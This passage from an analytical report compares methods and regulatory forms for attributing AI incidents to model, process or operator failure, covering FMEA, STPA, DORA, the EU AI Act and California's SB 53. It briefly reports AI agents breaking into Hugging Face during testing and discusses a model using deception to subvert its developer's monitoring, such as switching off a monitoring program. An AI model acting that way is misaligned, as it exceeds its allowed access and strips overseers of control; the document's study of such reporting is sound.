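- If independent reading catches less than 70% of the model's misses, halving them is better. The same is true if radiologists who are supposed to read independently do so for fewer than three quarters of these scans and rely on the flag for the rest.
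- If radiologists who rely on the flag already catch more than 60%, there is too little to gain from changing their habits.

The calculation also assumes that radiologists correctly read every scan the model flags, and that a bleed found late in the day counts as caught, which was not true for the patient in the missed scan. The least safe assumption is that a radiologist who relies on the model would still catch 40% of the bleeds it misses after it improves. Of the original 500 misses, she catches 200 and overlooks 300. If retraining mainly teaches the model to find obvious bleeds, it may find all 200 that she would have caught anyway and only 50 of the others, leaving 250 missed by both. If it finds only bleeds that she would have overlooked, 50 remain missed by both. The figure of 150 is midway between these extremes. A better model could also make radiologists less watchful.

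Adding a second model has the same problem. If it also misses 5% of urgent scans, and its misses are unrelated to the first model's, the two together would miss 25 of every 10,000 urgent scans. If both learned from similar scans and overlook the same bleeds, they would still miss 500. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents built on the same model often fail together, and they advise against multiplying failure rates without evidence that the failures are independent.

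Staff time could change the decision even where it doesn't change the ranking. Nobody knows in advance which unflagged scans are urgent, so radiologists would have to read all of them in full. If there are 40,000 non-urgent unflagged scans in addition to the 500 urgent ones, and a full reading takes two minutes longer, the hospital needs 1,350 extra hours of radiologists' time to catch 200 more urgent cases. That is almost seven hours per case, which may well be worth it for a bleed in the brain, but the hospital would have to find the staff.

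An instruction to "read independently" would be a weak action in the hospital ranking. The hospital could instead hide the flag until the radiologist has recorded her own finding. Even then, a scan's place in the queue would reveal the flag unless the software also changed the order. Restoring the operator's judgement is therefore mostly up to the people who design the worklist and set the staffing.

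### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers often choose controls before anything has gone wrong. A common method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways each part of a system could fail. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes a procedure in which the team first breaks the system down into its functions and identifies the ways each could fail, called failure modes. The team then traces the causes and effects of each failure mode and scores it, usually from 1 to 10, for severity (how bad the effect is), occurrence (how likely the failure is) and detection (how hard the failure is to notice). It multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and proposes actions for the risks it has found.

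With invented scores, part of an analysis for the hospital might look like this:

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model doesn't flag a small bleed | Few small bleeds in the training data | Treatment comes late | 9 | 5 | 8 | 360 |
| Worklist software loses a flag | An update changed the data format | Treatment comes late | 9 | 2 | 6 | 108 |
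| Model flags a normal scan | The patient moved during the scan | Radiologist loses a few minutes | 2 | 8 | 2 | 32 |

The scores help the team see how a control would work. Retraining the model lowers the occurrence score in the first row, and a second reading lowers the detection score. Keeping unflagged scans in order of arrival may lower the severity, because a radiologist would reach the bleed sooner.

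The priority number is crude. A failure scored 10, 2 and 3 gets the same product, 60, as one scored 3, 5 and 4, although only the first might kill someone. The scores are ranks, so a severity of 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 4. A team that worked strictly down the list could fix frequent minor failures before a rare disastrous one.

Pan and colleagues adapted the method to AI in a table of 12 failure modes, with causes, warning signs and controls but no scores. The table attributes unsafe actions by an agent to ambiguous operating procedures, excessive permissions, a mistaken target and having no way to undo the action. Only the mistaken target suggests a model failure, and the others are gaps in the organisation's arrangements. The controls are minimal permissions, an independent check before each action, human confirmation and a way to reverse the action. Because one row can list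 several causes, the team doesn't have to choose between blaming the model and blaming the process.

However, FMEA starts from individual components or functions, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes, and some accidents involve no faulty component. In an example from Pan and colleagues, an assistant for maintenance technicians retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, the technician follows it, and the repair goes wrong. Each part, examined alone, may appear to have worked.

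### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has based a rival theory on accidents of this kind. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that safety is a matter of control, whereas traditional methods treat it as a matter of preventing failures. Software seldom breaks, and in these accidents it usually does exactly what its developers intended, in a situation where that is unsafe.

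In her theory, a controller (a person, a program or a manager) acts on a process to keep it within safe limits. Here "process" means whatever is being controlled, such as a chemical reaction or a queue of scans. The controller relies on a process model, which is its information about the current state of the process, and feedback keeps that information up to date. Accidents occur when the controls can't enforce the limits, often because the process model is wrong or the feedback is missing. At the hospital, the worklist software controls the order in which scans are read. It treats an unflagged scan as one that can wait, and it gets no feedback to correct this when a doctor later finds a bleed.

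Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst pellets inside and produced gas. An automatic system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, the chimney where the plant burns off waste gas. That also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded, even though the safety devices had worked as designed.

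The operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot and did not respond to alarms, but nobody had trained them to start up the plant, and they expected alarms during a start-up. Designers had configured the control system for normal running, so it gave the operators little help, and it didn't show them how fast the temperature was rising. Both operators and designers believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. Leveson writes that most accident reports would record software and human "failures" and stop there.

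She offers one procedure for use before an accident and another for afterwards. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a team works through four steps:

1. It defines the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. It draws the control structure, from managers and regulators down to the equipment, with the commands and feedback that connect them.
3. It looks for unsafe control actions, such as a command that comes too late or not at all.
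4. It works out how each unsafe action could come about.

Investigators use Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) after an accident to work out why the existing controls did not prevent it. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare apply CAST to a Comair flight that took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The analysis starts from the requirement that the whole safety structure keep aircraft off wrong runways, then examines why it didn't, treating the pilots' mistake as one of the things to explain.

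Researchers have begun to use STPA for AI. One requirement in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) is that safeguards and oversight must match or exceed a deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. A company that gave an agent new tools but left its supervision unchanged could breach this requirement even if no component broke. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a loss can occur while every component in the control loop works properly.

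This is a serious objection to sorting failures into model, process and operator. An analyst who looks for the part that failed may find none, or may settle on the person nearest the event. At Moerdijk those people were the operators, but better operators would still have had wrong information about the catalyst.

The definition of process failure used here partly answers the objection, because it doesn't require anything to have broken. Moerdijk is therefore a process failure, like the queue rule. But the label is so broad that two companies could both record a process failure when one needs to retest its materials and the other needs to train its staff. They could use Leveson's method to identify which control to repair.

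Comparing many events still requires categories. European financial supervisors received thousands of incident reports for 2025, and nobody could compare that many control diagrams by eye. Leveson herself sorts causes into three levels: the events, the conditions that produced them, and systemic weaknesses such as production pressure or poor management of change. She argues that correcting the systemic weaknesses does the most good because they recur across many accidents. Investigators can establish that a weakness recurs only if they give it the same name each time.

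Her method also leaves some choices open. According to *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), STPA does not focus on the likelihood of risks. The hospital could use it to find that nothing corrects the worklist's priorities, but not to determine whether independent reading would save more patients than a better model. To compare those two options, the hospital would need rates like those in the constructed example.

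Some evidence suggests that older methods overlook important interactions. Leveson describes a study of a fertiliser plant where an expert team had carried out a HAZOP, a standard review in which engineers look for deviations from intended conditions, such as "no flow". The team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for shutting off a gas supply valve, and that omission contributed to a later hydrogen fire. A second team, which knew nothing of the fire, applied STPA to the same system. Both methods produced useful findings. However, the study covered only one plant, and Leveson developed STPA. She also says most published comparisons are methodologically weak.

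The approaches can be combined. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to the development of an image generator. After incidents, an organisation could give every event a broad label, fully analyse the controls for the few most serious, and record which control was inadequate. Analysts could later count the inadequate controls as well as the labels.

### What organisations do after an incident

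Researchers have catalogued the controls that experts recommend and, separately, the responses that news reports describe. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), a project led from MIT, sorts 831 recommended measures from 13 documents into four categories with 23 subcategories.

| Category | Measures | Share | Most common subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
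| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | |

These documents mostly recommend things for organisations to do. Only 47 measures, about 6%, come under model alignment or model safety engineering, the two subcategories closest to changing how a model behaves. No subcategory is devoted to an operator's training, workload or screen. One reason is that the documents mainly address companies that build or deploy the most capable general-purpose models, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that users receive less attention. They sorted the measures by type but did not assess whether any work. They say a critical next step is to match the measures to the risks they address.

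*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) compared this catalogue with practice, using 9,705 news articles from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and a monitor run by the OECD. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the responses described in each article and found at least one in 6,893 of them (71%). For an article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, the extracted responses included an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels and the use of machine learning to find harmful content.

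Many responses did not fit the MIT taxonomy, so Popchanovska and colleagues added nine subcategories, seven of them in four new categories:

- corrective and restrictive actions, such as withdrawing a feature or pausing a system's use in one country
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions, such as lawsuits, investigations and fines
- financial and market controls, such as compensation or a ban on sales
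- avoidance and denial, in which an organisation rejects responsibility or denies that harm occurred

The other two subcategories are incident investigation, and training and support, which gives measures for operators a place that the original taxonomy lacked.

The same model then assigned each article up to five of the resulting 32 labels, making 23,994 assignments in total. About 60% of these (14,365) were to the original subcategories and 40% (9,629) to the new ones. Popchanovska and colleagues describe this as a 67% increase in the taxonomy's coverage, which is 9,629 divided by 14,365. The number of subcategories rose by 39%, from 23 to 32.

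The 40% does show that experts' lists leave out much of what happens after an incident. Withdrawing a product is an obvious omission, since it is one of the few controls that work without a diagnosis. According to Popchanovska and colleagues, Air Canada suspended its chatbot after the bereavement-fare case. Suspending it would have stopped the wrong answers whether they came from the model, an outdated page or a faulty connection, but it also stopped the correct ones.

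But the labels reflect more than what organisations chose. Courts and regulators impose many of the legal measures, and journalists are more likely to report a lawsuit or an apology than a change to someone's permissions. In the 2,812 articles that mention no response, the organisations may still have acted. An incident covered by several articles can also be counted several times.

The extraction may be unreliable too. When Saeri and colleagues tried language models for a similar task, the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted measures, so the researchers did the extraction themselves. Popchanovska and colleagues checked 300 classified texts by hand. They also reworded the model's instructions and found that the share of labels in each category changed by only 1 to 3%, though this test would not detect a mistake that the model repeats under every wording.

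Despite the paper's title, the data can't show which responses work, because Popchanovska and colleagues recorded what people did after an incident, not whether it happened again. They count denial as a mitigation, although by their own description it limits liability instead of correcting the harm. The 32 labels describe only responses, so they can't show whether organisations repaired the part that had failed or the part that was easiest to change. Testing that would require knowing the cause of each incident, the response to it, and the rate of similar failures, relative to use of the system, before and after the response.

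## What do incident reports ask about cause?

Researchers who work from news articles have to infer most causes, but a regulator can require a company to state them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared three forms for reporting AI incidents and found that they approach cause in substantially different ways. The forms were the European Commission's, one from the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and one proposed by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Approaches vary even more when the comparison includes American state laws, the rules on medical devices, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers technology incidents at EU financial firms.

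| Scheme | Who reports | When | What the report asks about cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developer of a high-risk system | Within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause |
| OECD framework (29 criteria) | No fixed reporter; the framework is voluntary | No deadline | Whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, with categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error |
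| CSET proposal | Companies, if a government adopts it | Not in force | Categories of cause, with technical data and context |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most capable models | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York: 72 hours | Why the event qualifies and a short description, but no separate question about cause |
| DORA | Financial firms | Three reports, from a few hours to about a month | Fixed codes and a written account |
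| US medical device rules | Manufacturers and hospitals | Usually 30 days for manufacturers | Separate codes for the problem and for its cause |

### Cause as a condition for reporting

Under the AI laws, a company has to form a view about cause before it knows whether it must report. Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider, the Act's word for the developer, to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link with its high-risk system or finds such a link reasonably likely, as the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI* explains. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the company learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

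The link between an AI system and the harm may be indirect. According to a summary of the Commission's draft guidance by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), causation is direct if the harm would not have occurred but for the AI system, and indirect if the harm is a secondary effect. One example of an indirect link is a system that analyses a medical image incorrectly and leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis, which harms the patient. The two definitions overlap, since that patient would also have been safe but for the system. But the example shows that a doctor's mistake between the output and the harm does not remove the provider's duty to report, so the provider can't avoid reporting merely by calling the event user error.

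The missed scan itself would probably not lead to an Article 73 report. As adopted in 2024, the article limits reports on AI medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights, because manufacturers already report injuries under the EU's medical device rules.

California's law builds the cause into the definition of a reportable event. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in SB 53:

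- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or their modification or theft, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

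The fourth kind requires a diagnosis of the cause, even though it requires no harm. Suppose a model switches off a monitoring program. The event may be reportable if the model's developer concludes that the model was evading supervision, but probably isn't if the developer concludes that a faulty script was responsible. The company that would have to report the event makes this judgement itself, usually before any outsider has seen the logs.

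New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now uses California's definition. An earlier version set a threshold of death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. Developers could have applied that test without knowing why the harm occurred, but it would have excluded nearly every incident in the public databases.

Article 73 and the OECD's definition of an incident leave out near misses, but CSET's proposal includes them. So of the three, only CSET's proposal would produce reports that show the harm operators prevent.

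### The European Commission's questions

Once a provider has decided to report, it fills in a Commission form with the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", according to Sidhu and colleagues. The Commission expects the definitive root cause only in a later report. A provider could name a process failure in answer to the second question, but the first is worded as though something was wrong with the system. That wording does not fit a hospital's queue rule well, or an accident in which every component worked as designed.

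In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) similarly object that the draft guidance assumes one system, one event and one cause. Their main counterexample is Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without anyone arranging it. If each developer reported separately, each could truthfully write that its own system had worked. They want the guidance to recognise that unexpected behaviour can arise when several systems interact. That would help a provider decide to report, but somebody would still have to combine the separate reports.

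The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation page presented the guidance and the form as drafts on 26 September 2025. Companies could comment until 7 November, and Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*). It is unconfirmed whether a final version has been published, so the wording may have changed.

The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, has made the matter less urgent. It postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. These dates are not for Article 73 itself, but it covers only high-risk systems, so companies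 will probably have little to report under it before then.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and the Commission has published a template for that too. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists deadlines that appear to belong to this duty, including a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The firm criticises the template for having no field that marks a report as initial, intermediate or final. Without one, a supervisor reading a single report can't tell whether the stated cause is a first guess or the result of an investigation.

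The general-purpose duty may also miss some incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

### DORA's three reports

Financial firms in the EU have reported under DORA since January 2025. After a major incident, a firm sends its supervisor three reports, with deadlines that the Austrian supervisor sets out in FMA's *ICT-related incidents*:

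1. The initial notification is due within four hours of the firm classifying the incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after its discovery.
2. The intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first, even if nothing has changed.
3. The final report is due within a month of the latest intermediate report.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) contains the form. In the initial notification, the firm gives a general description that includes "possible causes" and states whether the incident began at a supplier or another financial firm. The intermediate report covers any temporary repairs and the incident's effects, such as the number of customers affected and the length of the disruption. Firms must complete the root-cause fields only in the final report.

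This order makes sense because in the first hours, the people who understand the system are busy restoring it, and much of the evidence hasn't been collected. The regulation lets firms estimate missing figures in the first two reports but not in the last. Firms also have to explain in the final report how their repairs will address each root cause, which they can't do until they know the causes. People also tend to keep the first label they give a failure. If Melbourne's cricket ground had filed a single report on the day two men allegedly carried guns past its scanner, the ground would have recorded a guard's mistake and nothing about false alarms.

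Waiting also delays a warning that other firms with the same equipment may need on the first day. A suspected cause is useful in that warning if readers know it is only suspected. A firm that finishes its analysis early may fill in the cause fields early or combine the reports.

In the final report, a firm must choose from five root causes even if its investigation didn't find the cause, because the form has no "unknown" option. A firm that has only a theory can say so in the written account, but its root-cause code will be the same as if it had proof.

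### DORA's cause codes

Below the five headings are 28 more detailed codes, and a firm may select as many as apply.

| Heading | Examples of detailed codes | Nearest category here |
|---|---|---|
| Process failure | Insufficient monitoring, unclear responsibilities, inadequate policies | Process failure |
| System failure | Ageing hardware, wrongly configured software, slow software | Integration failure, and model failure for lack of a closer code |
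| Human error | Omission, mistake, lack of skills, inadequate human resources | Operator failure, but also some process failures |
| External event | Natural disaster, third-party failure | Any kind of failure at a supplier |
| Malicious action | Fraud, deliberate internal actions | None |

The heading "human error" is misleading because it includes problems that usually result from management decisions, which this report would count as process failures. One category under it, "inadequate human resources", covers incidents caused by a lack of staff, and even by a lack of hardware or software. Another, lack of skills, includes lack of training. The European Supervisory Authorities reported that human error contributed to 12% of incidents in 2025, but they broke down causes only by the five headings, so some of that 12% may have been due to understaffing.

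Only process failures have a third level, whose 18 codes let a firm specify, for example, that the weakness was in software testing, change management or access control. The firm can't be nearly as specific about people or software.

The codes also overlap. If a bank had suffered an outage like the one AWS had with Kiro, it could justifiably have recorded the misconfigured permissions as a process failure (access management), a system failure (incorrect settings) or a human error (mistake). The bank may select all three but is not required to.

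The form has no separate code for a wrong answer from a trained model. The closest code, "software performance", covers slow responses and wasted computing resources, so a careful firm would choose "system failure: other" and explain. None of the form's 76 fields is specifically for reporting whether an AI system was involved.

### Separating the problem from its cause

Medical device regulators use separate codes for what went wrong and why. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum maintains a common set, which the US Food and Drug Administration and European regulators use. One list covers the observed problem, such as an incorrect result. Other lists cover how the manufacturer investigated, what it found and what it concluded. Possible conclusions include a design fault, inadequate training, an unintended error by the user, and a cause the investigation could not establish.

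Such codes let a manufacturer record that a glucose monitor gave a wrong reading because of an expired test strip, a cause that the broad label "malfunction" leaves out.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks and regulators, has developed FIRE, a common format for incident reports. An unofficial web edition of its annex *Cause Types* has two fields besides the type of cause. "Causal strength" records how confident the firm is in its diagnosis, and "causal origin" records whether the cause lay within the firm, at a direct supplier or further up the supply chain. A bank could therefore record a supplier's inadequately tested change as a change management failure at that supplier, whereas many DORA reports would record only an external event. The list of causes still includes "third-party failure", which a bank can choose if it doesn't know more or doesn't want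 to give more detail.

*Cause Types* also separates a badly designed process from a good one that somebody didn't follow. DORA has no such pair of codes, although the distinction often determines whether the fix is to rewrite a rule or speak to an employee.

### The missed scan on two forms

The table shows the missed scan under the cause fields of the OECD form, as Sidhu and colleagues describe them, and of DORA's final report. DORA doesn't apply to hospitals, so this is only an illustration. It assumes the hospital chose the queue rule.

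| Part of the event | OECD form | DORA final report |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses the bleed | Contributing factor; failure of the model | System failure: other. Or external event: third-party failure, because a supplier built the model |
| The queue rule sends the scan to the end | Failure of the system | Process failure: inadequate policies and procedures |
| The radiologist takes the missing flag as reassurance | Overreliance | No code |
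| She reads too quickly although she has time | Human error | Human error: mistake |
| She reads too quickly because the hospital has too few staff | No obvious category | Human error: inadequate human resources |
| The three causes combine | Written account only | Written account only |

The OECD form records automation bias, which DORA has no way to code. This is an advantage for AI incidents, because it indicates that the operator's mistake followed from the model's. But none of the OECD causes that Sidhu and colleagues mention describes the organisation. A reporter would have to record the queue rule as a property of the system, and a reader wouldn't learn that the hospital had chosen it or could change it.

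DORA has the right heading for the queue rule, but it classifies the radiologist's case less well. Her case goes under "human error" whether she was careless or her department was short of staff. Only the detailed code distinguishes the two causes, so supervisors who publish totals by heading will count them together.

Neither set of codes can record that the causes depended on one another. The scan was late because the model hadn't flagged it, and the reading was short partly because the scan was late. DORA also requires a written description of the sequence of events and of "all underlying reasons and primary factors", which would be more useful for this accident than all the codes.

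### One cause or several

If every report names one cause, the percentages for each cause add up to 100%. Reporters also have to decide which cause mattered most, and a company can't spread the blame by selecting every cause. One cause per report may be enough for a supervisor who has to choose which problem to inspect next year.

The reporter has to leave out causes that were just as necessary as those recorded, and the reporter's preference then appears on the form as though it were a finding.

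DORA lets firms name several causes for an incident, but in 2025 they recorded only about 1.2 per incident. Part of the reason may be that it's easy to tick the first box that fits and move on. And if a bank leaves "process failure" blank, a reader can't tell whether it looked for one and found nothing or never looked.

A better form would require one of three answers for each heading: it contributed, it did not, or the firm doesn't know. This would take longer to fill in, and some firms would answer "did not" five times without much thought. But a false "did not", unlike a blank, is a statement that a supervisor can challenge. FIRE is a compromise that records one primary cause and leaves room for others.

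### Fixed codes or free text

Only codes make it practical to compare thousands of reports. They also prompt the reporter, since an engineer who sees "unclear responsibilities" on a list may consider a cause she would not have thought of with an empty box. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with too little guidance may produce uninformative reports.

However, a list of codes is fixed when it is written. Sidhu and colleagues note that a technology-based scheme written before the current generation of AI models would now place most incidents under "other". Revising the codes solves this, but then incidents can't be compared with those from earlier years. DORA's codes are recent, yet a wrong output from a trained model already belongs under "other".

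Fixed fields do not guarantee clean data either. The European Supervisory Authorities found that some firms had entered dates where the form asked for an amount of money. They also had to translate some free-text answers that firms had written in other languages.

Codes and written accounts work best together, as in DORA, because they have different limitations. A later analyst can apply new codes to a good written account, but can't reconstruct a sequence of events from a code. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that authorities make reports available in a machine-readable format so that researchers can add finer categories afterwards. Researchers would need access to the text to do this, and companies will resist publishing accounts that reveal customers' data or security weaknesses.

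### The reporter's attribution or an independent one

Every scheme here relies mainly on the reporter to name the cause. Companies have the logs and the staff who know the system, and they can start investigating at once. They can also investigate thousands of incidents a year, which no public body could. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, took about 20 months to finish its report on the Tempe crash.

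That investigation also shows why independence matters. The operator and Uber each had reasons to blame something else, but the Board could obtain the streaming records, the videos and the company's disciplinary files, and it published findings that embarrassed both. American law bars the use of the Board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so its investigators can look for causes without deciding who pays. A company's report doesn't keep the search for causes separate from liability in this way, and the company's lawyers will probably read the report before the regulator receives it.

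Under Article 73, a deployer that has an incident must inform the provider, but the provider investigates and reports the cause. Suppose a bank's lending model rejects a group of applicants because the bank connected it to the wrong data. The provider may not know how the bank connected the model, and it benefits if the regulator blames the bank. The bank has more of the evidence, but it benefits if the regulator blames the provider. After the American ground stop of November 2026, the network contractor and the equipment manufacturer contradicted each other in public, and outsiders learned more from the two accounts than they would have from either alone. A regulator could get the same benefit by requiring separate statements of cause from the provider and the deployer whenever they disagree.

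The Act requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is useful for preserving evidence because a developer can replace a model in minutes, and the faulty version may then be hard to recover. The rule doesn't cover the deployer's records, such as staffing rosters and approvals, which an investigator would need to identify a process failure.

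A regulator cannot independently investigate every incident, but it could investigate the most serious ones and check a random sample of the other reports against the underlying records. The sample would show how often companies misattribute incidents and which causes they tend to over-report. Readers could then allow for that bias in the unchecked reports.

### A proposed common form

Sidhu and colleagues end their survey with their own template for incident reports. The reporter first states whether the report is initial, follow-up or final, and whether they are a developer, a deployer, a user or a third party. They must then describe what the system did without explaining it. Causes have a separate part, with a written account of suspected contributing factors and nine boxes, of which the reporter can tick any number. Three boxes are for technical issues in the data, the model or the system.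 Four are for the deployment setting, the user's actions, the surrounding organisation, and gaps in policy or governance. The last two are for outside causes and "unknown".

Of the AI forms, the template comes closest to dividing causes into model, process and operator failure. For the missed scan, a hospital could tick "model issue", "organisational context" and "user behaviour", and lose less information than it would on the OECD form. "User behaviour" is a fairer label than "human error" because it doesn't imply that the user did anything wrong.

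The process boxes overlap, though. The queue rule could be recorded as deployment context, organisational context, a policy gap or even a system issue, and two hospitals with the same rule might tick different boxes. An analyst could later combine the first three into one category for process failures. "System issue" is harder to place, since it might mean a fault in the connecting software or a decision about how to use that software.

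The template also departs from Sidhu and colleagues' principle that reporters should state whether each piece of information is known, estimated or unknown. It follows this principle for dates, the number of people affected and economic damage, but for causes it has only a box for "unknown". Every other cause remains "suspected", even in a report marked final. A confidence field, like the one in FIRE, would let a company replace its early suspicion with a finding.

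Sidhu and colleagues call the template a starting point and do not report testing it. A simple test would be to give several people the same case file and compare the boxes they tick, as researchers have done with HFACS.
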